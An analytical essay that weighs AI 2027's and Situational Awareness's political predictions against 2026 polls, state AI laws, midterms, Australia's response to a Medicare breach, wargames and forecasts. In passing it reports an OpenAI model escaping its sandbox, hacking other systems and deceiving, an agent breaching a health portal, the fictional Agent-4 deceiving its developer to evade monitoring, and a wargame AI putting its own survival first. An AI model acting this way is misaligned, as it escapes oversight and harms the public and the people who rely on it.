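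Navigator Research found that AI's net favourability rose from −9 in September to +1 in early October, when people were hearing a mix of good and bad news about AI. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could produce a swing of about eight points, so the real improvement may be small. YouGov, by contrast, reported in September that concerns about AI were rising quickly.

The 2026 incidents differ from the scenario's leak in ways that would make a weaker reaction likely:

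- **Who revealed it.** Companies mostly disclosed the incidents themselves, whereas the leak exposes something OpenBrain was hiding.
- **What people learned.** The article in AI 2027 also covers bioweapons and the automation of most white-collar jobs, whereas most of the real stories were about hacking that caused little visible harm.
- **How the news arrived.** The real disclosures came out over several months, and the leak is one sensational story.
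- **Whose problem it was.** The Medicare case is the closest to a cover-up, since the Australian government didn't find out for months. But Gallup polls Americans, who had less reason to care about Australian health data.

The incidents also competed for attention with the midterm campaign and the aftermath of a war, so many Americans may never have heard of them.

Focus groups suggest that the stories can work on people who do hear them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how conservative and liberal men and women responded to messages about AI risk in July and August. One case for safety guardrails worked with all four groups. It began with problems people already had, including jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it),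 hacked others and acted deceptively. It turned to future catastrophes only after that.

People in a focus group have to pay attention, so their reactions don't predict what they would do at home. But they suggest that the escaped model was most useful as one step in an argument that began with everyday complaints. In AI 2027, the New York Times article could play a similar role because it combines the scheming AI with job losses. The real incidents had no single story like that, and no politician repeating it every day.

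The results therefore count against a simple version of the claim, in which any credible report of a misbehaving AI causes alarm. They are weaker evidence about a story as shocking as the scenario's. If the leak raises mentions of AI by 16 points, from 4% to 20%, and each real disclosure had a tenth of that effect, three disclosures would have added nearly 5 points, and Gallup would have noticed. But effects on opinion may not add up like this. People might ignore a dozen small incidents and then react strongly to the first one that hurts somebody they know.

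A better test would be to interview the same people before and after a major incident, and ask whether they had heard about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) already has a suitable panel. It surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and interviewed 1,241 of them again in June and July, with many of the same questions. The second round ended on 19 July, before most of the disclosures, so it could serve as a baseline for measuring later changes in opinion.

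## Have legislatures reacted as the scenarios describe?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law restraining the development of advanced AI, which matches *AI 2027*. But Congress had twice declined to stop the states from regulating AI, and California and New York had passed laws on the most capable models. Voters then gave the opposition party control of Congress. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* say almost nothing about state AI laws, attempts to block them, or a change in control of Congress.

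### What the scenarios leave out

In both scenarios, public anger matters mainly if it reaches the president. In real American politics, angry voters can also get laws passed in other ways, and those laws can fail at more points.

State legislatures can act without the president's agreement. A company that is based in California or wants customers there has to obey California law, so one large state can regulate a national industry even if Congress does nothing.

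Courts decide whether those laws stay in force. A company can ask a judge to suspend a state law, and a state can ask a judge to protect it from the federal government. AI 2027 dismisses the courts in a footnote, although a two-year lawsuit could matter a lot if AI progresses more slowly than in the story.

Campaign money affects which bills legislators dare to support, often long before a vote. It should matter most on issues that voters dislike but don't rank highly, because a legislator who defies the industry then risks expensive attack adverts and gains few votes. In 2026 polls, voters disliked AI but didn't rank it highly as an issue.

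In AI 2027, Congress subpoenas administration officials in October 2027, but the scenario skips the November 2026 midterms, which would decide who runs that Congress. Committees need a majority or a willing chair to issue subpoenas, and chairs from the president's own party might refuse.

### Congress leaves the states alone

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Lawyers call it pre-emption when federal law displaces state law. Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes out of 100. In the Senate, supporters turned the ban into a condition for receiving some federal broadband money. Many state officials from both parties objected, and a compromise to shorten the ban to five years failed.

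On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once the ban was certain to fail. But a Republican Senate still rejected a measure that the White House and much of the industry wanted.

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republicans were seeking support for similar language. Their leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but dropped the idea in early December.

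President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over those laws, told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. The government has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and Congress had just declined to pass one for this purpose.

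In AI 2027, OpenBrain hopes in early 2027 that the White House will override state AI laws on its behalf. The real White House was willing to override such laws, but it needed Congress to do so.

### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, a law on frontier AI (the most capable models), in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. It also protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks. Shortly after Trump's order, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

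Neither law limits how capable an AI may be, so both are compatible with AI 2027's prediction that no law restrains development. They fit its account of secrecy less well. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. When OpenBrain, which works from San Francisco, decides in January 2027 to keep Agent-2 to itself, it would arguably have to tell state officials about the dangers its safety team had found, but in the scenario only federal officials know.

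Agent-4 would be an even clearer case, because SB 53's reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenBrain's lawyers could argue that the evidence from September 2027 was only circumstantial. Even if OpenBrain reported the incident, at its pace that month it would make about two years of algorithmic progress in the 15 days allowed for reporting. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026.

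SB 53 might still change the story, because an employee could take the memo to California's attorney general with legal protection, and the state might start asking questions before the New York Times did. The law was still a bill when AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025, so the team couldn't have known its final form or whether it would pass. But California's legislature had already passed the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, so state action was foreseeable.

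### The bargain that Congress hasn't made

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national AI law. It asked Congress to override state laws that it considered unduly burdensome, but to let states keep some powers, such as protecting children. It opposed creating a new federal AI regulator.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a different bargain in June. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law.

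The regular audits in the bipartisan AI draft would be a stronger rule than anything Congress passes in AI 2027. But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and trade unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

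The bargain is difficult because supporters of strict rules lose less by waiting than the companies that want pre-emption. If Congress does nothing, California's law stays in force and other states can copy it. Supporters of strict rules will therefore accept pre-emption only in return for federal rules that are clearly better than the state ones, and the companies that most want pre-emption are likely to resist rules that strict. More public hostility to AI might make a federal law less likely for a while, because defenders of the state laws would expect better terms later.

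Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, found that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, described legislators as more willing to regulate than before, but unlikely to do so quickly. In December, Congress had little time left to pass the bills. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

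### Data centres divide the Democrats

Opponents of data centres have won more from governments than people worried about rogue AI. In August 2025 the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a temporary statewide ban on large ones, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. AI 2027 includes nothing like either measure, though Maine's shows that a backlash can win a vote in the legislature without producing a law.

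In Congress, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, also called in June for a freeze on construction. Josh Gottheimer, a moderate Democrat, wants to keep building so that America stays ahead of China. An article on Rep. Lieu's official website describes the Democrats as polarised over AI, with support for a moratorium spreading from the far left towards the mainstream.

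In AI 2027, it is mostly the White House that fears China and the public that fears AI. In reality, both fears divide a single party, the one that will control Congress in 2027.

### What the industry's money bought

A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on an election if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. The first big AI super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. A rival network, Public First, followed within months and says it supports tighter regulation. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

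AI companies therefore funded both sides of the argument about regulation. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's rivals push for rules in July 2027 because they are falling behind. The funding of Public First suggests that companies may also want regulation for other reasons and start funding campaigns for it well before they are losing.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Other legislators could take that as a warning, though Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

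Leading the Future then became much more cautious. Sledge reports that by 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. It may also have wanted to gain goodwill in Congress cheaply by buying adverts for candidates who were certain to win. The unspent money can still intimidate politicians who face election in 2028.

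### The midterms

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says anger about data centres helped shape key races.

AI and cryptocurrency super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

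Most of the losing money, though, came from cryptocurrency groups, which spent more than $64 million of it on one Senate race in Ohio. The AI groups' largest general-election expense was nearly $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina to Annie Andrews. An AI group called Alliance for a Better Future backed losing Republicans in Iowa, Kansas, Maine and Michigan with sums between $81,000 and just over $1 million. Those sums are small for a Senate race, and many Republicans without AI companies' support also lost that night.

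Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". But Public First had an interest in that interpretation, and its own record was mixed. It helped unseat a Republican in Colorado, but it also spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a Republican who lost.

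The midterms are better evidence that AI money couldn't save unpopular candidates than that voters chose candidates because of AI. In April, few senior congressional staffers expected AI to be among voters' top issues. A fair test would compare the swing to the Democrats in similar districts with and without a disputed data centre.

### Was AI 2027 right about Congress?

The scenario's prediction of federal inaction has come true so far, but it was an easy one because Congress passes few major laws on anything. The subpoenas and the payments to displaced workers don't occur in the scenario until late 2027. AI Futures Project dismisses Congress as slow, poorly informed, and either divided or deferential to the president, and those claims are easier to test now.

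The prediction that Congress would defer to the president has held up poorly. Trump's party controlled both chambers in 2025 and 2026, yet Congress did not pass the pre-emption of state AI laws that he wanted. Its inaction frustrated the president and much of the industry and left the states free to regulate, whereas in AI 2027 inaction by Congress only helps OpenBrain.

Congress was divided, but much of the division doesn't fit the scenario's picture of an alarmed opposition facing a determined president. Obernolte and Trahan wrote a bill together across party lines, while Pallone and Gottheimer disagree about whether to build despite belonging to the same party. They are arguing about what to regulate and who should do it, and a frightening leak wouldn't settle either question.

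The slowness of legislatures is part of the explanation. In April 2025 the House voted 409–2 for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Trump signed it in May, eleven months after it was introduced in the Senate. That is quick for Congress but longer than the whole intelligence explosion in AI 2027. The president and several large technology companies supported the bill, so a law to restrain those companies would presumably take longer.

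It is harder to judge how well informed legislators were. They had heard from Sam Altman and from Daniel Kokotajlo himself in 2026, but a public hearing does not necessarily show them what a company's unreleased models can do.

The election makes the scenario's subpoenas more believable, because Democratic committee chairs will be able to investigate a Republican administration from January. But it makes a law to restrain AI only a little more likely, because Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers (290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes).

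An opposition that controls Congress can also bargain over government funding, which AI 2027 overlooks. The president needs Congress to fund the government for each financial year, which starts on 1 October. Democrats could refuse to pass a spending bill unless it included, say, a limit on using AI to do AI research. In the scenario, the article about Agent-4 comes out in October 2027, when many of these negotiations could still be going on. Trump might accept a government shutdown rather than such a limit, but he couldn't ignore Congress as the president does in the story.

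### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia's response to the OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal is a rare measure of how fast a government can react to an AI incident.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2026 | Agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI learns of the breach, by its own account | 44–74 |
| By 25 September 2026 | Government tells the public | 99 |
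| 10 November 2026 | Government promises a regulator and mandatory rules | 145 |
| Early 2027 | Government plans to introduce the legislation | About 200 or more |

The government proposed a law about 46 days after the breach became public, less than half the time it had gone undisclosed. Under the proposal, companies must allow independent evaluation of their models, keep them secure and quickly report incidents, and a new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Reportable incidents include "misaligned behavior", according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026).

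Ministers also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review they had commissioned in September. One suggestion is a new crime of failing to prevent harm, which would apply if a company failed to take reasonable precautions and its model then did something harmful (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

But much of the work had started earlier. On 15 July, before even OpenAI knew about the breach, the government created an office to design and legislate AI standards (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Office of AI*). Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, notes that the office's first proposals, in a September consultation paper, covered large data centres and already included incident reporting for companies that train frontier models. The breach probably made the rules tougher and added the regulator,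 but a government that started from nothing would need longer than 46 days.

Australia's prime minister can also regulate AI more easily than an American president. Anthony Albanese's party has a large majority in the lower house, though it needs other parties' votes in the Senate. Australia has no leading AI company to protect from Chinese competition. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), thinks the government has judged that local concern about AI favours action even if Washington objects.

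The breach did little direct harm, and no one had to leak it to a newspaper. So a modest incident can push a government towards legislation without first making AI the country's biggest worry, if officials have a plan ready. AI 2027 doesn't include this path. In its race ending, superintelligence arrives about two months after the leak, so even a government as fast as Australia's would have announced its law by then but not passed it.

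Foreign leaders do react in AI 2027, but their summits achieve nothing. Australia has more to bargain with, because AI companies want to build data centres there. When the breach became public, OpenAI's partner was waiting for approval for a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney, and Anthropic's local partner needed permission for one in Queensland more than three times as large. State governments could make approval depend on how the companies behave. But a company in OpenBrain's position, with a superhuman AI researcher running in American data centres, might decide it could do without Australia for a few months.

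## Does the story form bias the politics, and can wargames or forecasters correct it?

Stories about the future tend to leave out disruptions, and they make the events they include seem more likely than they are. Both problems affect how *AI 2027* portrays politics. Wargames can correct some of this, but mostly for the groups represented by a player, usually presidents, security officials and companies. Forecasting questions cover politics more widely, but few specify how capable AI would be at the time.

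### Shocks that are each unlikely

In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, several major disruptions slow AI down. AI Futures Project explained in its reply why its own story leaves such disruptions out. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, a writer who picks the most likely outcome at every point will leave out all three, even though at least one will probably happen. The team says this is part of why its median date for AGI is later than the date in its story.

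If the three shocks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance of at least one is about 66%. With five such shocks, it would be 83%. A story that leaves out all three shocks can be the most likely single story and still have only about a one-in-three chance of being right that none of them happens.

Real shocks often share causes, though. A war over Taiwan would probably crash the stock market, and a crash could bring people onto the streets. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the next few years are tense, in which case each shock has a 60% chance of happening, and a 60% chance that they are calm, in which case each has a 10% chance. Each shock still has a 30% chance overall, but the combined results change:

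| How the shocks are related | Chance of at least one | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 66% | 3% |
| More likely in tense years | 54% | 9% |
| Always happen together | 30% | 30% |

Correlation between the shocks makes a story with none of them more likely, but it also makes a story in which they all happen together about three times as likely as if they were independent.

The team expects shocks like its three examples to delay AI, so leaving them out makes AI advance faster in the story. Leaving out shocks that speed AI up could offset some of this effect. A war, for example, might speed AI up if it led Congress to pay for data centres.

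The 30% argument suits exogenous shocks better than public unrest, which is largely a reaction to AI itself and so becomes more likely as AI improves. If the same numbers are applied to years of fast and slow AI progress instead of tense and calm years, unrest has a 60% chance when progress is fast and still has a 30% chance overall. *AI 2027* describes very fast progress, so it should use the 60% figure and, by its own rule, include the unrest.

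*AI 2027* includes a backlash in October 2027 but leaves out an earlier one strong enough to slow AI down. To justify that omission, the team would need to estimate the chance of such a backlash in a world where AI is already improving as fast as it does in the story. Assuming the same world could support the team's treatment of a market crash, because investors may be less likely to panic while AI is doing more and more valuable work.

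### Why extra detail persuades people

A story needs many things to happen together, so it is less probable than any one of them. People often judge it more probable, a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. Their paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes an experiment with 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would then be suspended.

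The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. The second figure should have been lower, because every case of an invasion plus a suspension is also a case of a suspension, but it was more than three times as high. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension that they might not have thought of themselves.

Each group of forecasters saw only one version of the question, so no individual forecaster gave contradictory answers. Readers of a scenario also see only one version, in which a government takes over a company after a leak and a public outcry, and they don't separately estimate how likely a takeover is from any cause.

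The leak in *AI 2027* serves much the same purpose as the invasion of Poland. It gives the Oversight Committee a reason to consider slowing down, and it comes just before the committee votes. Suppose, for illustration, that once the safety researchers have written their memo, there is a 60% chance that someone leaks it, a 40% chance that, if it leaks, it does so before the vote, and a 50% chance that the article then causes a backlash as large as the one in the story. The whole sequence would have a 12% chance, although none of the steps seems far-fetched.

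The same memo leads to both the leak and the researchers' request to the committee, so the timing is less of a coincidence than it looks. But the order of events is still an authorial choice. A committee that meets in private could easily vote while a newspaper was checking its facts, and public anger would then come too late to affect the decision.

A backlash could be likely even if the leak is not. The public could also turn against AI after mass layoffs, a deadly accident or an attack on a hospital's computers, and each additional route makes some kind of backlash more likely. Because a story has to pick one route, it can make that route seem too likely and the backlash seem too dependent on it.

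Relying on one story also encourages anchoring, in which people start from an initial estimate and don't revise it enough. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that this happens more often when planners use a single scenario. The two endings of *AI 2027* share everything up to the vote, including the assumption that the public has no effect on the pace of AI before then. A planner who prepared for both endings would still be anchored on that assumption.

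### What writing a scenario is good for

Kokotajlo accepts that adding detail makes a forecast less likely to come true. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) quotes him saying that anyone who tells a full story will get "a whole ton of things wrong". He sees stories as a complement to ordinary forecasts with dates and probabilities.

He defends the story form by arguing that writing out every step changes what the writer believes. An outcome that sounded crazy may turn out to need only reasonable steps, or a plan that sounded sensible may have holes that nobody can fill. A story also gives people something definite to disagree about, whereas two people can argue for hours about a "fast takeoff" without noticing that they mean different things by it.

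AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that anyone who proposes a policy should test it by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone is acting in their own interests. For example, someone who wants America to beat China to AGI has to decide what America would do with a year's lead. America might sabotage China's project, sell China the technology, or just enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI might discover that they like democracy but have no plan.

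The team found a problem in its own work this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology.

*Scenario Scrutiny* compares the test to asking a building firm for a blueprint. A firm without one shouldn't get the contract, but having one isn't enough to win it. This is a reasonable standard, though a policy can fail the test because of the scenario its critics choose. The paper uses *AI 2027* to argue that making companies legally liable for harm would miss the main problem. In that scenario, a liability law passed in 2026 wouldn't save anyone by the time OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind.

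But *AI 2027* contains no such law, so its crisis develops without liability. A company that had spent a year facing lawsuits and nervous insurers might have demanded better evidence of safety before building Agent-4. The team anticipates part of this objection and says people should argue about which scenario is plausible. That is fair, but the test is then only as good as the scenario's account of Congress and the companies.

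*Scenario Scrutiny* acknowledges other drawbacks. A scenario doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of, and it would be awkward to write, "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI." Writers may also come to believe a story simply because they have imagined it in detail. The paper recommends writing several scenarios with different starting points and branches.

One reader of the post also objected that it makes little sense to ask whether everyone is following their interests when Trump's tariffs and export policies seem to be based on whim. AI Futures Project replied that a plan may depend on a president acting against his interests, as long as its authors explain why he would. Another reader pointed out that every scenario makes unstated assumptions about who is allowed to decide, who can overrule them and who will obey without being forced. This objection is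 more serious for *AI 2027*, which deals with Congress and the courts in a footnote.

*AI 2027* also does badly on the team's own test. In the race ending, the opposition has a popular cause and an election a year away, but the scenario gives it nothing to do after the subpoenas.

Some writers leave political reactions out on purpose. GO-Science, the British government's science office, updated its *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. Its five stories, built from six major uncertainties, include no intervention by the British government, because officials are supposed to try out different policies in each one. The stories can therefore help a minister compare policies, but not predict which one the minister will choose.

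### Who gets to play

A tabletop exercise replaces one writer's guesses with the choices of several people, so it might catch an incentive that the writer missed. Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes an afternoon playing the game based on *AI 2027*. It works roughly like this:

1. About a dozen people sit round a table, and each plays someone with influence over AI. A member of the *AI 2027* team runs the game.
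2. AI improves at the pace in *AI 2027*. Each 30-minute round covers a few months.
3. The players pursue their characters' goals, using what they know about fields such as AI and national security.
4. The organiser decides what follows from their choices, and the next round begins with more capable AI.

Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its goals, which made it an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The other roles Adler mentions are the president, the president's chief of staff and the AI safety community, which had a single player. Adler doesn't mention anyone playing Congress or the voters, though one of the dozen players may have.

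AI Futures Project argues that its games produce realistic scenarios because each player follows the incentives of a role. This reasoning applies only to groups that have a player. If nobody plays the voters, the organiser has to decide how angry they are, and the person playing the president responds to the organiser's opinion of the public. In the comments on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, someone who had played an AI Futures game wished the simulation were more accurate, because the results depended on quick rulings by a busy game master.

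The starting assumptions can matter even more than the rulings. In one version of the game, the American government was more alarmed and competent than its players would normally expect, and the humans won easily by pausing AI. In another, China's government was the alarmed and competent one, and the AIs won easily. The second game started about nine months before superintelligence, which was too late to play out the several years of elections, state laws and rejected data centres through which much of the real opposition to AI has developed.

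*AI 2027* drew on about 25 exercises, but it doesn't report how often the players nationalised a company, leaked a memo or voted to slow down. Even if it did, 25 games would be too few for a precise estimate. If the president took over the leading company in 15 of them, the true rate for similar players could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Players from the same professional circles might also share mistaken ideas about how presidents behave, which more games wouldn't correct.

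Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues studied *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players represent the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu. They drew on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. In these games, the organisers saw races between countries make the world less stable and unexpected crises change the course of AI development. Players repeatedly made international agreements and then had trouble keeping them.

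This evidence is weakened by the chance that organisers remember best the games that fit their expectations. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, the president refuses a treaty even though China offers unprecedented concessions. The *Intelligence Rising* games suggest that some kind of agreement is more likely than a refusal, though it might not last. But agreement may come more easily in a game, because players acting as presidents don't have to defend it to the Senate or to voters.

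The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, also publishes reports on its AI games. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion and the participants agree on a recommendation for the president. RAND ran a second scenario in the *Infinite Potential* series, Robot Insurgency, four times. Its players form a committee of the National Security Council and respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

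Games like these are a good way to learn what security officials would recommend in a crisis. They can't show whether Congress or the public would matter, because they are designed to give the decision to the president. That design is correct if *AI 2027* is right about who will be in charge, but the games provide no evidence that *AI 2027* is right.

Real legislators are willing to play wargames. Defense One (2026) reported that members of Congress from both parties played one in July 2026 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The game began with a huge Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in the summer of 2027, which left officials unsure whether China planned to invade. A similar game about AI could present legislators with the leaked memo and record whether they issue subpoenas, hold up the budget or do nothing. The public is harder to represent,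 but the organisers could show the fictional news to a survey panel between rounds and use the panel's answers in the next round.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can estimate the probability of a political step that a story either includes or leaves out. In June 2025, Metaculus launched a series of questions about the scenario's main milestones, with input from its authors (ChristianWilliams, 2025, *Forecast AI 2027*). The questions cover the race with China and government oversight as well as AI's abilities.

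These forecasters generally think the government's most dramatic moves probably won't happen. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) gave a 20% chance that the government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029. By June 2026 this had risen to 23%, and forecasters gave a 9% chance that the US would make an agreement with China to limit frontier AI before 2029.

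Aschenbrenner calls a government AGI project inevitable and expects it by the end of 2028. A government taking control of just one project by then would be a much smaller step. If forecasters give that step a 23% chance, they can't consistently give his prediction a higher one, so either he or they must be badly wrong.

The comparison with *AI 2027* is less direct, because the forecasts average over worlds where AI progresses quickly and worlds where it doesn't. Suppose forecasters see a 30% chance that AI progresses as fast as in the story, and a 10% chance that the government takes control if it doesn't. An overall forecast of 23% then implies about a 53% chance of government control if AI does progress that fast. So someone could accept the Metaculus figure and still think the story's government takeover is more likely than not, given the events that precede it.

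Conditional questions would separate these possibilities. In Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026*, 12 forecasters predicted that AI would be capable of developing AI software in July 2028 if the United States restricted computing power before 2026 and in April 2027 if it didn't, a difference of about 15 months. The government imposed no such restriction, so the first prediction can't be checked.

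Twelve people are too few for much confidence, and the restriction doesn't necessarily explain the gap between the dates. The government would be more likely to restrict computing power if AI looked dangerously close, and in that world AI might arrive early even with the restriction. But this is one of the few forecasts to estimate how a political decision would change the timeline. AI Futures Project has also asked sceptics for bets that apply only if an intelligence explosion happens in 2027 or 2028. Similar bets on subpoenas or government control would test its political predictions separately from its technical ones.

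The wording of a question can matter as much as the forecast. In June 2025, 18 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025) gave a 10% chance that the government would have this power over frontier AI before 2028. A year later the government used an export control to make Anthropic withdraw its best models. This stopped a deployment in practice, but the government probably still lacked the formal veto power that the forecasters were asked about.

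*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a more detailed workshop. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy studied who had developed earlier inventions, including the computer and the atomic bomb, and held a discussion before making their estimates. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would be the first to build a certain level of advanced AI, assuming that someone in the United States built it by 2035. The forecasters alone averaged 28%, so the policy experts thought it more likely.

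The participants were very unsure, with a 90% confidence interval from 11% to 61%. In the full report, they gave only a 4% chance to a nationalised company building the system and 3% to the government legally compelling a company to build it. They therefore thought that if the government did lead, it would probably use gentler means. This is consistent with Aschenbrenner's expectation of a "suave orchestration", though the participants were less certain than he was.

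Forecasters have a poorer record of predicting how much the public will care about AI. In a survey by AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends, 421 people predicted how AI would develop in 2025. Epoch AI found that their median forecasts were about right for most tests of AI's abilities. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's top problem by the end of the year, when only about 0.6% did. They also underestimated the combined annualised revenue of leading AI companies, which was $30.4 billion rather than the $16 billion they expected.

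Most of these forecasters had some experience in AI, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. People who often think about AI may overestimate how much other people think about it. A few predicted figures above 5% because they expected job losses and safety concerns to get much more attention.

AI Futures Project's staff did better. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Larsen came 16th and Kokotajlo 41st out of 413, and that the staff who shared their results did particularly well on public concern. This supports their argument that Gallup's figures are hard to move, but it is only one question in one year, and it doesn't show that they know how a frightening leak would affect those figures.

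Metaculus forecasters have become less confident that concern will surge. Their forecast for Gallup's question in January 2028 fell from 19.3% in August 2025 to 11.7% in July 2026. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, predicted 2% for December 2026, with a 20% chance of 7% or more. Gallup's figure for September was 1%.

Cotra also expected optimists about AI to outnumber pessimists by 4 points at the end of 2026, which looks too high because most polls this year have shown the opposite. Traders in Manifold's play-money prediction market *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* gave about an 85% chance that, in the last YouGov poll of 2026, more Americans would expect AI's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits than the reverse. They gave only an 11% chance to a net figure below −30, the range where *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain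 in July 2027.

### Kokotajlo's earlier forecast

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier story about AI, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, using much the same method as in *AI 2027*. He made his best guess for one year, treated it as true and then guessed the next, so a mistake in one year can affect all the later ones. If each year's account of politics had an independent 80% chance of being broadly right, the chance of getting all five years of a five-year story broadly right would be 33%.

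When Collier went through the essay with him in 2026, much of its technical story had held up well. More than a year before ChatGPT, he had predicted that companies would stop relying only on bigger models and have AI work for longer before answering. He had also expected computer-using AI agents in 2025 and AI assistants in 2026. But he was too optimistic about how fast companies could build chip factories.

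The political predictions were more mixed. Kokotajlo foresaw the American fight with China over chips, although he put it in 2024 and it began in 2022. But he also expected a flood of AI propaganda from 2024, with partisan AIs and much more online censorship. He thought that by 2026 liberals and conservatives in the West would use completely separate sets of technology. Elon Musk bought Twitter and some users left for rival sites, but most people still share the same search engines, chatbots and phones.

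Kokotajlo thinks he went wrong partly by extending a political trend. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to favour the left when they moderated posts, and he expected them to do this more effectively with AI until conservatives built alternatives. AI became about as capable as he expected, but the companies mostly lost interest in doing this, and some started to support Trump. He isn't sure how wrong he was, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

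The chip prediction may have been easier because it depended on rivalry with China, which both American parties took seriously. The propaganda prediction depended on technology executives' party loyalties, which can change after one election. *AI 2027* relies on both kinds of judgement. The rivalry with China will probably last until 2027, but it is much harder to predict whether the president will still trust his tech industry advisers after a backlash.

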